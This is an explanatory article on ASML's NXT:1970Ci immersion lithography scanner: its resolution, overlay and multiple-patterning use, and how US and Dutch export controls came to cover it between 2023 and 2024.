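# The ASML NXT:1970Ci lithography scanner and the export controls on it

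## 2013 to 2022: what the NXT:1970Ci is and what it can print

The TWINSCAN NXT:1970Ci is a lithography scanner, a machine that prints the patterns of computer chips onto silicon discs called wafers. ASML, a Dutch company, shipped the first one in the third quarter of 2013. It was then the company's most advanced immersion scanner, a type that prints through a film of water, and it is now a mid-range model. ASML calls the same machine the NXT:1970i in its export statements.

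In October 2023 the United States restricted the supply of the NXT:1970Ci to advanced Chinese chip factories, and in September 2024 the Netherlands took over the licensing. Much of the argument about these controls concerns what the machine can print, which depends on how fine a pattern its lens can project and how accurately it can lay one pattern over another. The lenses in ASML's immersion scanners have barely become sharper since 2007, but the scanners have become more accurate at placing patterns with almost every model.

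### How an immersion scanner prints a layer

A modern chip has about a hundred layers. To pattern one of them, the factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and passes it through a scanner, which ASML's *Lithography principles* describes as essentially a projector. Light shines through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and a lens shrinks the image onto the wafer. In ASML's immersion machines, the image is a quarter the size of the mask pattern and covers a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres. The machine prints almost 100 fields per wafer, one after another. Within each field, the mask and the wafer slide in opposite directions past a narrow slit of light, so the image builds up strip by strip. ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics* puts the accelerations at 5 g for the wafer and 15 g for the mask. Chemical steps then turn the exposed pattern into a physical one.

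The light comes from an argon fluoride laser with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm), in the deep ultraviolet (DUV). How small a feature it can print follows from a formula, the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* sets out:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the smallest feature size, and λ is the wavelength. NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k1 represents everything else in the process and has a physical minimum of 0.25.

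Ultra-pure water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. A dry lens reaches only about 0.93, according to the company history *TWINSCAN* (Timings, 2021), and ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* says anything above 1 is impossible without water. The steepest rays would reflect back into the glass instead of crossing into air, but water lets them through. With k1 at its minimum, the formula gives about 52 nm for the dry lens and 36 nm for the immersion lens.

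Factories do not work at the 36 nm floor. The chip industry's joint forecast, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2.0* (ITRS, 2015), gives two reasons: the tolerance for small process errors becomes unacceptably low, and shapes such as line ends become impossible to print. It sets the practical limit at a half pitch of about 40 nm. Pitch is the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next, so a half pitch of 40 nm means lines 40 nm wide with 40 nm gaps. ASML's specification for the *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci*, a close relative of the 1970Ci, gives the same limit of 40 nm, or 38 nm with a special form of illumination.

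These figures are different from the numbers in the names of chip generations. No particular part of a "14 nm" chip measures 14 nm. One published "22 nm" design that ITRS cites had a half pitch of 40 nm in its finest metal layers, which is the smallest that a single immersion exposure can print.

The 1970Ci's resolution was not new in 2013 either. In *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography* (2007), ASML announced a scanner with the same aperture of 1.35 and a resolution of 36.5 nm. That machine processed 131 wafers an hour and placed one layer on another to within 4.6 nm. The 1970Ci processes nearly twice as many wafers an hour and places layers with less than half the error.

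Part of the speed comes from the two wafer tables that give the TWINSCAN line its name. While the machine exposes a wafer on one table, it loads and measures the next wafer on the other, and then the tables swap places. Raaijmakers (2021), reporting on a conference talk by Bart Paarhuis of ASML, describes two sensors that take the measurements. One maps the height of the wafer's surface, which can vary by as much as 1,000 nm, so that the scanner can keep each part in focus. The other locates alignment marks from earlier layers, which are used to determine the wafer's position and orientation and how previous processing has stretched or bent it.

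### Overlay

Overlay measures how accurately one printed layer lines up with the one beneath it, and a lower figure is better. Paarhuis explained that if a feature sits slightly to one side of the feature below, the two have less contact area. This raises resistance, so the chip runs slower and uses more energy.

ASML quotes overlay in more than one way. The later export rules use dedicated chuck overlay, which ASML measures under the strictest conditions. A chuck is a wafer table, and "dedicated" means that the same machine prints both layers with the wafer on the same table, so any small peculiarity of the table affects both alike. In the test Raaijmakers describes, the scanner prints a grid of 49 marks in a field, prints a second layer of marks, and then reads both with its alignment sensor. The error is the distance between where the marks are and where they should be. Matched-machine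 overlay is a looser measure that compares the scanner with a reference wafer. ASML specifies the 1965Ci at 2.5 nm or better for dedicated chuck overlay and 4.5 nm for matched-machine overlay.

On a real chip, other process steps add errors that neither number includes. AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* reports that ASML planned for a total error of up to 3.5 nm on a 7 nm chip, with up to 2.5 nm of it from the scanner. For a 5 nm chip, the limit on the total error was 2.4 nm.

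### Two exposures for one layer

Chipmakers reached the limit of a single immersion exposure in the late 2000s. The successor technology, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light of 13.5 nm, was still years from production, so they turned to multiple patterning. This technique builds one fine layer from several coarser exposures or process steps.

Parallel wires 32 nm wide with 32 nm gaps form a pattern that repeats every 64 nm. A single exposure cannot print them, because the practical limit is a repeat of 80 nm. The chipmaker therefore divides the wires between two masks, with the odd-numbered wires on the first and the even-numbered ones on the second. Each exposure then prints a pattern that repeats every 128 nm, well above the limit. The first exposure prints wires 1, 3 and 5, and the second prints wires 2 and 4 midway between them.

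If the second exposure lands 2 nm too far to the right, every wire keeps its width, but the gaps alternate between 34 and 30 nm. With the 4.6 nm error of the 2007 machine, they would alternate between 36.6 and 27.4 nm.

Ghaida and Gupta's *Design-Overlay Interactions in Metal Double Patterning* cites roadmap figures that allowed an overlay error of 20% of the smallest dimension in an ordinary layer, or 6.4 nm in this example. Line widths could vary by only 7%, or 2.2 nm. Double patterning turns an overlay error into an error of width or spacing, so the 7% limit applies to it. A machine with 2 nm overlay just meets that limit. Under the same rule, a machine with a smaller overlay error can print a finer chip. The minimum gap is 36 nm with an error of 2.5 nm, 29 nm with an error of 2 nm, and 23 nm with an error of 1.6 nm.

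The rule is rough, and Ghaida and Gupta's own simulations suggest that it can be too strict. They modelled wires of this size with the full 6.4 nm of error. When a wire had a neighbour on one side only, its capacitance, which affects signal speed, changed by 9 to 10.6% on average. With neighbours on both sides, the change was 1.4%, because one gap narrows as the other widens and the effects nearly cancel. Designers can also spread wires out where there is room. But if the process prints the gaps instead of the wires, the error changes the width of the wire and the effects no longer cancel. The insulation also sets a limit, because it breaks down if it becomes too thin. Tech Design Forum's *Lithography challenges threaten the cost benefits of IC scaling* modelled a two-exposure layer with a 48 nm pitch and took 12 nm of insulation as the minimum for 1.2 volts.

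Self-aligned patterning, another form of multiple patterning, depends less on overlay. The factory prints a set of coarse lines, deposits a thin film on their sides and removes the original lines, which leaves two fine lines for every coarse one. Repeating the process leaves four. The thickness of the film mostly determines the spacing. The fine lines still have to be cut into usable pieces, and each cut needs another exposure that must be aligned with them.

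ITRS put the practical limits of immersion at a half pitch of 20 nm with doubling and 10 nm with quadrupling, and noted that chipmakers were already quadrupling some layers in 2015. Contact holes, the vertical connections between layers, gain less, because doubling shrinks their pitch by only about 30% and quadrupling by about 50%. The lens therefore does not set a hard lower limit on the feature sizes that an immersion scanner can help to make, and Chinese chipmakers without EUV machines later relied on this. Each division adds masks and process steps, which raises the cost and creates more places where an error can enter. Throughput also matters for more than cost, because a layer that needs four exposures occupies a scanner four times.

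### The launch and the neighbouring models

ASML designed the 1970Ci for this kind of work. In its October 2013 results release, ASML (2013) described the new machine as "optimally suited to multiple patterning at the 20/14 nanometer node". The company promised overlay below 2 nm, focus control below 20 nm and throughput of more than 250 wafers an hour.

Customers took to it quickly. By January 2014 ASML had shipped four more and had orders for another 14, according to its annual results (ASML, 2014). By the end of March the backlog had reached 24, about half of all non-EUV machines on order, according to its first-quarter release (ASML, 2014). The non-EUV machines ordered that quarter had an average price of 35.7 million euros across all models. Customers went on to use the 1970Ci beyond the chip generation ASML built it for. *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes*,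 an ASML conference paper by de Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues (2016), described it as widely used in high-volume production of 16, 14 and 10 nm chips.

The models closest to the 1970Ci are the 1950i of 2008, the first in the NXT series, and the 1965Ci, which ASML added in early 2014 for customers who cared more about cost. The 1980Di followed in September 2015, and the 2000i came after that. All the later models in the table keep an aperture of 1.35 and a best resolution of about 38 nm, so they differ in overlay and speed.

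| Model | Overlay | What the overlay figure is | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1950i | 2.5 nm | Launch performance, from Timings | over 200 |
| NXT:1965Ci | 2.5 nm or better | Specification, dedicated chuck | — |
| NXT:1970Ci | below 2 nm | ASML's launch figure | over 250 |
| NXT:1980Di | 1.6 nm or better | Specification, dedicated chuck | 275 |
| NXT:2000i | 1.4 nm | Trade press, from Raaijmakers | 275 |

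The figures are of different types. Sources disagree on the 1950i, for which Raaijmakers gives an overlay of 3 nm and 175 wafers an hour. ASML's launch releases for the 1970Ci did not specify the overlay test. The 1970Ci number is probably a dedicated chuck figure, because it falls between the dedicated chuck specifications of the 1965Ci and the 1980Di.

A scanner can also perform better in a demonstration than its specification requires. When ASML announced the 1980Di, it reported a demonstrated dedicated chuck overlay of 1.2 nm (ASML, 2015), but its product page, *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, specifies only 1.6 nm or better. The later NXT:2050i has a specification of 1 nm and best test results of 0.7 to 0.8 nm. A good machine in good condition can evidently beat its specification by about a quarter, so comparing one model's demonstrated figure with another's specified figure gives a misleading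 picture of the difference between them.

By 2021 the best scanners in the range performed well above the 1970Ci. The 2050i processed 295 wafers an hour, and its successor reduced single-machine overlay to 0.9 nm, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i*.

### Upgrades in the field

A scanner's model name indicates its performance when it left the factory, but ASML sells upgrades that can bring installed machines up to the level of a later model. When it launched the 1970Ci, the company said that about 250 NXT:1950i and NXT:1960Bi machines in customers' factories could reach the same performance this way. It also made the 1965Ci upgradeable to the level of the 1970Ci and its successor. With the 1980Di in 2015, ASML made every 1970Ci upgradeable to 1980Di performance in the customer's factory.

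This is possible because ASML tightened overlay mostly by improving parts and software while keeping the same optical principle. *Extending immersion lithography down to 1x nm production nodes* (de Boeij, Pieternella and colleagues, 2013), published in the year of the launch, describes better calibration of the grid by which the machine measures position, and corrections for the heating of mask and lens. *Immersion and dry scanner extensions for sub-10nm production nodes* (Weichselbaum, Bornebroek and colleagues, 2015) describes further improvements, including wafer stages with steadier motion and better temperature control, and sensors that could read fainter alignment marks. For the 1980Di, de Graaf and colleagues listed active control of the mask's temperature and a higher-contrast alignment sensor. Some of these improvements are hardware, so an upgrade can include new components as well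 as software.

ASML has announced how many machines could take the upgrades, but not how many were upgraded. By 2022, two scanners that left the factory as 1970Cis may therefore have differed, with one still at its launch overlay of just under 2 nm and the other at the 1.6 nm of a 1980Di.

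## 2019 to 2023: how US rules came to cover the machine

The controls on ASML's sales to China began with its most advanced machines and later extended to less advanced ones. In 2019 the Dutch government, under pressure from the United States, withheld a licence that ASML needed to ship an EUV scanner to a Chinese customer. ASML could still sell the 1970Ci and its other immersion scanners to Chinese customers.

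On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers American export law, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and some equipment for making them. It also restricted Americans' support for advanced Chinese chip factories (fabs). The newly listed equipment was for depositing thin films and included no scanners. BIS also required a licence to supply advanced fabs with any goods under US jurisdiction. A foreign-made product falls under US jurisdiction when its American content exceeds a set share, called the de minimis level. That level was 25%, which had exempted ASML's products, according to van Gerven (2023), in *New US export restrictions sideline Dutch government*.

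The Netherlands then agreed to add its own controls, "begrudgingly" according to *All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023), an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group. In January 2023 ASML (2023) reported that governments had taken steps towards an agreement. When the Dutch government announced that it would control only the "most advanced" immersion scanners, ASML said in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* that it took this to mean the NXT:2000i and later models.

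### The Dutch line at 1.50 nm

The Dutch *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* requires exporters to have a licence to export certain chipmaking equipment from the European Union to any destination. It was published in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, on 30 June 2023 and took effect on 1 September 2023. An immersion scanner needs a licence if it can print features of 45 nm or less, as calculated by a formula in the rule, and has a maximum dedicated chuck overlay (DCO) of 1.50 nm or less. The rule also covers specially designed parts, and the software and technology for developing, producing or using such a scanner.

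The trade minister said that advanced chips could contribute to weapons systems, so the government needed to check the end user before a machine was exported. She expected few applications, with 24 at the start and 20 a year after that. The overlay limit falls between the values for the 2000i and the 1980Di, so the rule clearly did not cover the less accurate 1970Ci.

### The American rule of October 2023

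The US Bureau of Industry and Security released its own rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, on 17 October 2023, published it on 25 October and put it into effect on 17 November. The rule uses the same two tests as the Dutch rule but adds a second overlay band. Entry 3B001.f.1.b of the Commerce Control List, the American list of goods that can need an export licence, now covers scanners with a maximum dedicated chuck overlay of 1.50 nm or less. A separate line covers those above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm.

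A Dutch scanner with less than 25% American content was outside US jurisdiction even if it was listed. BIS therefore added section 734.4(a)(3), which removes the de minimis level for scanners in the upper band, so that any American content can bring the machine under US law. ASML's scanners have some, and Goujon and Kleinhans point to the lasers from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. They also read the rule as reaching equipment with no American link at all. That is probably too broad, since a de minimis level only determines how much American content is needed, but the question doesn't affect scanners with Cymer lasers.

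The zero level applies only to machines destined for the development or production of advanced-node chips. BIS defines these as any of the following:

- logic chips with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it, or with a technology node of 16/14 nm or less
- NAND flash memory with 128 layers or more
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, with a half pitch of 18 nm or less

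One company complained that "technology node" has no consistent technical meaning. BIS agreed and tied the term to the node ranges in a 2016 industry roadmap.

BIS's introduction to the rule applies the zero de minimis level to advanced-node chips in general, but the regulation refers only to logic chips. A 1970Ci destined for an advanced Chinese memory fab was therefore still subject to the ordinary 25% de minimis level.

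The zero level also does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has the item on its own control list. A footnote mentions Japan, which had listed immersion scanners in July 2023. The Netherlands did not qualify for the upper band because its list covered machines only up to 1.50 nm. In September 2024, it used this exception to take over the licensing. BIS kept the 25% level for the lower band, presumably because Dutch licences already covered those machines.

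Applications to supply an advanced Chinese fab faced a presumption of denial. This changed to a presumption of approval if the fab belonged to a company from the United States or an allied country, or if a foreign product outside US jurisdiction could do the same job. BIS would also consider whether the parties had signed their contract before 18 October 2023.

### How the tests apply to the 1970Ci

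The first test is the Rayleigh formula with the factor k1 fixed at 0.25. The result is called the minimum resolvable feature size (MRF). For the 1970Ci:

MRF = 193 × 0.25 / 1.35 = 35.7 nm

This is well under the 45 nm limit. All the immersion scanners in the table below have the same result, while dry scanners exceed the limit. The MRF test therefore separates immersion scanners from dry ones, and only the overlay test distinguishes between immersion models.

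The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, had used a factor of 0.35 in its list. With that factor, the 1970Ci's calculated resolution is 50.0 nm, which is above the 45 nm limit, so the machine is not covered. A 193 nm scanner would need an aperture of 1.50 to reach the limit, which is more than water immersion allows. The Dutch government set the factor at 0.25 in June 2023, and the American rule uses the same figure. BIS mentions the overlay bands and the new definition of DCO when it explains its amendments to the entry, but it does not say that it changed the factor.

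For the second test, Goujon and Kleinhans list the 1970Ci with a DCO of 2.0 nm or better, which is consistent with ASML's launch figure. This places the machine within the range covered by the US rule but outside the Dutch one. Upgrading it to the level of the 1980Di would not change that.

| Model | Specified DCO | Dutch licence rule, September 2023 | US list, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1965Ci | 2.5 nm or better | Not covered | Not covered |
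| NXT:1970Ci | 2.0 nm or better | Not covered | Upper band |
| NXT:1980Di | 1.6 nm or better | Not covered | Upper band |
| NXT:2000i | 1.4 nm or better | Covered | Lower band |
| NXT:2050i | 1.0 nm or better | Covered | Lower band |
| NXT:2100i | 0.9 nm or better | Covered | Lower band |

By ASML's specification, the NXT:1965Ci falls outside the American band by 0.1 nm, and Goujon and Kleinhans class it as uncontrolled. That conclusion depends on using the specified figure, since individual machines can perform better. Both governments refer to a "maximum" DCO, which suggests the largest error the manufacturer allows rather than the best result a machine has achieved. The treatment of the 1980Di supports this reading. Its specified overlay is above the Dutch limit, and ASML treated it as exempt even though its demonstrated overlay would have put it under the Dutch rule. A 1965Ci upgraded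 to 1970Ci performance would be harder to place outside the American band.

### Restricted fabs and other Chinese customers

The rule changed little for most Chinese buyers. A 1970Ci came under US law only if it was going to an advanced logic fab, so a Chinese factory making older types of chip could still order one without a US licence, and it didn't need a Dutch licence either.

ASML's *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), issued the day the rule was released, said the company understood the rule to apply to a limited number of fabs in China. ASML expected the rule to affect the regional split of its sales in the medium to long term, but not to materially affect its financial outlook. Van Gerven reports that Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told analysts the 1980Di was "off limits for a handful of fabs", but not for the vast majority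 of Chinese customers. PhoneArena's *U.S. bans exports of certain ASML lithography machines to China* gives Wennink's estimate that the rule would affect 15% of the company's sales in China. These remarks concerned the 1980Di or the business as a whole, but the 1970Ci is in the same overlay band and was subject to the same conditions.

ASML's account fits poorly with one of BIS's reasons for the controls. BIS had determined that the newly listed equipment was, "with limited exceptions", used only for logic chips with non-planar transistors or at 16/14 nm and below. If most Chinese buyers of mid-range scanners were making older chips, this determination was wrong for those scanners. The rule was much narrower than BIS's reasoning suggests, because it covered a machine only if it was destined for advanced production.

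Several companies asked BIS for a list of the restricted fabs, because two exporters could investigate the same customer and reach different conclusions. BIS did not publish one. It replied that it would add companies to its Entity List, a public list of restricted parties, as it identified them, but that exporters would still have to investigate everyone else. BIS used "facility" to mean a building, so a single site could contain both a restricted fab and an unrestricted one. US law also requires an exporter of chipmaking equipment or parts to get a licence if it does not know whether a Chinese fab makes advanced chips.

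Goujon and Kleinhans expected this to be a heavy and continuing burden, especially at sites with several production lines. BIS also told exporters to treat a customer's advertised ability to make advanced chips as a warning sign.

### Parts, software and servicing

The rule did not ban the servicing of 1970Cis throughout China. It restricted servicing at advanced fabs, through provisions on goods and on people.

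The American list covers specially designed components and accessories as well as whole scanners. Related entries cover software for developing, producing or using the machines, and technology for developing or producing them. In American export law "use" includes installation, maintenance and repair, so the software entry covers software that runs or maintains a scanner. The technology entry does not cover maintenance know-how, although the Dutch rule does for the scanners it controls. BIS allows only one licence exception for this equipment, for US government use, so exporters cannot use the exceptions available for other goods' replacement parts and software updates.

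The rule's coverage of parts from outside the United States is less clear. BIS's introduction extends the zero de minimis level to specially designed items for upper-band scanners, but section 734.4(a)(3) mentions only equipment.

American parts were easier to control. Section 744.23 requires a licence for any item subject to US law, even one on no control list, if the exporter knows that it will be used in a Chinese fab producing advanced-node chips, including advanced memory. The control list also appears to require a licence for an American part specially designed for a 1970Ci, even if the scanner is in an older-generation fab, because a part's listing does not depend on where it is used. BIS would review an application for such a fab case by case, without a presumption of denial.

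The restrictions on people, in section 744.6, apply to "US persons", who include American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, as well as American companies. A US person needs a licence to ship equipment to a Chinese-owned fab that produces advanced-node chips, to help someone else ship it, or to install or service it there. This holds even if the equipment is outside US jurisdiction, so it could apply to a 1965Ci as well as a 1970Ci.

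According to Goujon and Kleinhans, the 2022 version of these restrictions had made American staff a liability for foreign companies. In 2023 BIS exempted individual Americans who work for a company headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a company from China or another arms-embargoed country owns a majority of it. The Netherlands is one of those allied countries, so an American engineer employed by ASML could service a 1970Ci in an advanced Chinese fab without a licence under section 744.6. The exemption did not cover American companies or the goods involved. A new laser part from Cymer in San Diego would still require a licence, which BIS would refuse by default.

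Servicing at older-generation fabs remained open to all US persons. BIS added an exclusion for it, to keep the controls focused on advanced production.

### Why the American line was lower

Both governments measured the same properties, and they may well have agreed on what Chinese chipmakers could do with immersion scanners. According to Goujon and Kleinhans, they differed in how far they would go to slow Chinese chipmakers' progress. Shortly before the American rule, Huawei had released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm-class processor. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had presumably made the processor with immersion scanners and multiple patterning. BIS set its threshold for advanced logic at 16/14 nm, a generation that the 1970Ci had helped to produce in volume. If the rule had not covered the 1970Ci and 1980Di, SMIC would still have had a supply of suitable machines.

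Critics argued that such a threshold could not deny China advanced chips and might speed up its efforts to develop its own equipment. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had made 7 nm processors for Apple without any EUV machines, and Apple sold more than 116 million phones containing them in 2019. Chinese fabs already owned immersion scanners and could make 7 nm chips the same way.

Goujon and Kleinhans accept much of this but note that phone processors are an easy case because they are small. They compare Apple's A13, at 98 square millimetres, with Nvidia's A100 AI chip, at 826. About 600 A13s fit on a wafer, against 66 A100s. If 20 random defects each ruin one chip, 97% of the A13s survive but only 70% of the A100s. Multiple patterning creates more chances for error, so relying on older scanners ruins a larger share of large chips than of small ones. The example is illustrative, but it shows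 how a control could slow the production of AI chips even if it did not stop that of phone chips.

The United States had acted without Dutch agreement, and van Gerven wrote that it had sidelined the Dutch government. Reports in June had already suggested that the US would go further than the Dutch. Companies commenting on the 2022 rule had warned BIS that unilateral controls encourage foreign manufacturers to design American parts out of their products. BIS answered that it preferred multilateral controls but considered the security concerns too urgent to wait for them. ASML publicly promised to comply and asked the US authorities to clarify the rule's scope.

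ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license*, issued on 1 January 2024, reported that the American rule restricted certain "mid critical" immersion scanners, the class below the 2000i, for a limited number of advanced production facilities. It also disclosed that the Dutch government had recently revoked part of a licence for shipping NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i scanners in 2023, which affected a small number of customers in China. Verdict noted reports that the United States had put pressure on ASML. The revocation did not affect the 1970Ci, which still needed no Dutch licence.

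## September 2024 to 2025: how the Netherlands took over the licensing

From November 2023 ASML applied to The Hague to export the NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners, and to Washington to supply a 1970Ci or 1980Di to an advanced Chinese logic fab. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, says the company struggled to keep up with the separate requirements. Members of the Dutch parliament also asked what the American rule meant for Dutch sovereignty. In September 2024 the Dutch government put the 1970Ci and 1980Di on its own control list, and ASML's applications for them moved from Washington to The Hague.

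### The order of 6 September 2024

Reinette Klever, the minister for foreign trade and development, signed the order on 2 September. The government gazette published it on 6 September as *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2024), and it took effect the next day. It replaced the equipment list attached to the 2023 order. A new item, 3B801.f.6, covers scanners that meet the 45 nm resolution test and have a maximum dedicated chuck overlay (DCO) above 1.50 nm but no more than 2.40 nm. The 1970Ci, specified at 2.0 nm or better, falls within these limits, which are the same as those of the American upper band. Sterling reports that the Dutch text adopted American wording.

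The order also added item 3D806, which covers software specially designed for the development, production or use of these scanners, and item 3E806, which covers the technology required for the same purposes. The list's general heading covers specially designed parts and accessories.

The security reason given in the explanatory note is that scanners in this band can help make chips with an advanced architecture, which can contribute to certain advanced military applications. In the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), Klever added that technological advances had increased the risk, "especially in the current geopolitical context". Sterling links the interest in the two models to SMIC's success with multiple patterning. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said that week that Chinese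 chipmakers would be able to reach 7 nm, 5 nm and eventually 3 nm with this technique, but that worsening yields would make the chips uneconomic.

The ministry expected nine licence applications at first and five a year after that. One licence can cover several machines, as did the one that ASML reported partly revoked in January 2024, which may explain why these numbers seem so low for a rule that applies to exports to most of the world. The ministry estimated the cost to companies at no more than €24,000 at the start and €25,000 a year, a tiny fraction of the price of a scanner.

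### How the applications moved

The Dutch order changed American licensing, although it does not mention American law. It did so through an exception in section 734.4(a)(3) of the US regulations. Under that exception, the zero de minimis level does not apply if the country that first exported the machine has it on its own control list.

On 6 September, ASML needed a US licence but no Dutch one to ship a new 1970Ci from the Netherlands to an advanced logic fab in China, even if American components made up less than 25% of the machine's value. The de minimis level for such a shipment was zero, so the scanner's American content, however small, put it under US law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would refuse the licence by default.

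From 7 September the machine was on the Dutch control list, so the ordinary 25% level applied instead. The machine was below that level, so US export controls no longer applied to it. ASML now needed a Dutch licence rather than an American one.

ASML (2024) described the change in the same way on the day of publication. It cited the American section by number and said the company would apply to the Dutch government "rather than the US government" for licenses to ship the 1970i and 1980i.

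BIS later amended its regulations to match. As of August 2026, the footnote to the exception in BIS's *Part 734* names the Netherlands as well as Japan, although it dates the Dutch listing to 9 September, two days after the order took effect. BIS also made the exception more precise. It had applied to a country with "a commodity" on its control list, which could literally have meant any commodity, and BIS changed the wording to "this commodity".

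The table shows which licence ASML needed for a new 1970Ci with less than 25% American content, immediately before and after the change.

| Destination | Until 6 September 2024 | From 7 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic fab in China | American | Dutch |
| Advanced memory fab in China | None | Dutch |
| Older-generation fab in China | None | Dutch |
| Fab in Taiwan or South Korea | None | Dutch |
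| Fab elsewhere in the EU | None | None |

The exception covers only foreign-made machines, so the United States kept its controls on American-made parts for advanced Chinese fabs and on US persons who support those fabs.

### Tighter control or a new address

Most exports of the 1970Ci needed no licence under the American rule, which depended on the customer's fab. The Dutch rule applies to every export of the machine from the Netherlands to a country outside the EU, whichever fab is buying it. When the original order came out, the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) explained that exporters apply to Dutch Customs and that the trade minister is responsible for the decision. Under that order, published in the Staatscourant, the government can attach conditions to a licence and can withdraw it for reasons of foreign or security policy.

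The Dutch control therefore covers many more transactions. It may be weaker on paper for an advanced logic fab, because BIS applied a presumption of denial and the Dutch order contains none. Dutch officials assess each application by the nature of the goods, the stated use and the end user.

Two members of parliament from the liberal VVD asked Klever whether she wanted to limit ASML's exports to China. On 4 October she answered no, writing that the measure was country-neutral and that it required a licence for exports but did not ban them (*Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America*, Tweede Kamer, 2024).

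A licence requirement can still have nearly the same effect as a ban. After the Netherlands began to require licences for the NXT:2000i and later models in September 2023, ASML warned Chinese customers not to expect deliveries from the start of 2024 onward. The Dutch rule has the same wording for the 1970Ci, so its effect depends on how the government applies it.

The available evidence suggests that the Dutch government has not used the licensing requirement to stop sales to older-generation fabs. ASML called the order a "technical change" and expected no effect on its financial outlook for 2024 or the longer term, which suggests it did not expect the Dutch to block sales that had never needed a US licence. In its 2025 report *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which favours stricter controls, still complained that advanced DUV equipment was banned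 only for specific Chinese companies and that others in China could buy it.

Sales figures cannot settle the question. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that sales to Chinese buyers, all of them legal, made up 70% of ASML's immersion sales in 2024. But that figure covers every immersion model, and the new Dutch rule was in force for less than four months of the year. Klever also declined to discuss individual licences for particular destinations, so outsiders cannot compare Dutch refusals with American ones.

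The change simplified ASML's paperwork, because the company could again send all its licence applications to one address, "a Dutch one" (van Gerven, 2024, *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules*). The Dutch government also regained the power to decide on exports of a Dutch product, though it did so by adopting the US rules.

China's Commerce Ministry said it was dissatisfied with the Dutch decision and accused the United States of coercing other countries into tighter controls to preserve its "global hegemony". Klever would not disclose what she had discussed with the Americans. She told parliament that the Netherlands had intensive contact with its partners but made its own decisions.

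### Parts and servicing

The order made a larger difference to 1970Cis that were already in Chinese fabs. A scanner needs spare parts, software updates and technical support throughout its working life. Under the American rules, servicing a 1970Ci in an older-generation fab was mostly unrestricted. From 7 September 2024, exporting specially designed parts, software or technology for the machine from the Netherlands to any fab outside the EU required a Dutch licence, whatever chips the fab made.

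This was not clear to everyone at first, partly because of a Bloomberg report on 29 August about a separate matter. Citing anonymous sources, Bloomberg said the Dutch government would not renew some of ASML's licences to service machines in China and supply spare parts when they expired at the end of the year. Van Gerven (2024) noted in *ASML faces more restrictions in China* that the plan was thought to concern the company's best immersion scanners. It could hardly have covered the 1970Ci, which then needed no Dutch licence.

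The foreign ministry responded on 10 September. It confirmed that the licence requirement covered parts and updates for the 1970 and 1980 models and indicated that it was not planning additional restrictions on servicing, according to Reuters' *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says* (2024).

Laurens Dassen, the leader of Volt, asked Klever whether she intended to let the parts licences lapse. In *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), she neither confirmed nor denied the report. She wrote that announcing a licence requirement did not mean the government would stop granting licences, and that officials would assess the risk of each application. She confirmed that the control covered exports of specially designed parts, software and technology for servicing, and that this now included servicing for the older scanners. When the VVD members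 asked how many parts licences for China existed and how many would expire that year, she refused to say.

Dassen also questioned the policy's logic. He pointed out that Chinese companies could make advanced chips on older ASML machines only if they also used American etching equipment, which American firms had been free to sell until October 2022. He also argued that withholding lithography would push China to develop its own and that Europe would lose leverage. On the first point, Klever said only that effective measures and a level playing field mattered. On the second, she took note of his view and repeated that export control was not an export ban.

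The Dutch government appears never to have announced a general refusal to renew servicing licences. Neither of its 2025 amendments contains one, and both leave existing licences valid until they expire. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a later trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, warned that a proposed American law could leave ASML unable to do any business in China. His warning implies that ASML still had business there, but it does not show whether the government has refused licences for particular fabs.

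Dutch controls on parts cover only those specially designed for a listed machine, so parts for older, unlisted scanners can leave the Netherlands without a licence. In Tom's Hardware's *ASML under fire for selling DUV equipment to Chinese firm*, Judith Huismans of the research institute RAND Europe criticised this gap and suggested that governments consider controlling such parts too. A part designed for both the uncontrolled 1965Ci and the 1970Ci would be a difficult case, because the two machines are so closely related.

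### Used machines

ASML has sold the 1970Ci since 2013, and many of these machines are in fabs outside China. The Dutch order applies to a used machine, as it would to a new one, if ASML brings it back to the Netherlands and sells it from there. It does not cover sales that ship from elsewhere, such as a chipmaker in Taiwan selling its machine directly to a Chinese fab.

On a plain reading, the American zero de minimis rule does not cover such resales either. Its exception depends on the country "from which the foreign-made item was first exported", which for an ASML scanner is the Netherlands, however often it has been resold. Before September 2024, American law covered the transfer of a used 1970Ci from Taiwan to an advanced Chinese logic fab. After the Dutch listing, this rule no longer covered it unless the machine exceeded the 25% level. The move to Dutch licensing therefore appears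 to have opened a gap for resales, except where controls in the country where the machine stood, such as Japan's, applied.

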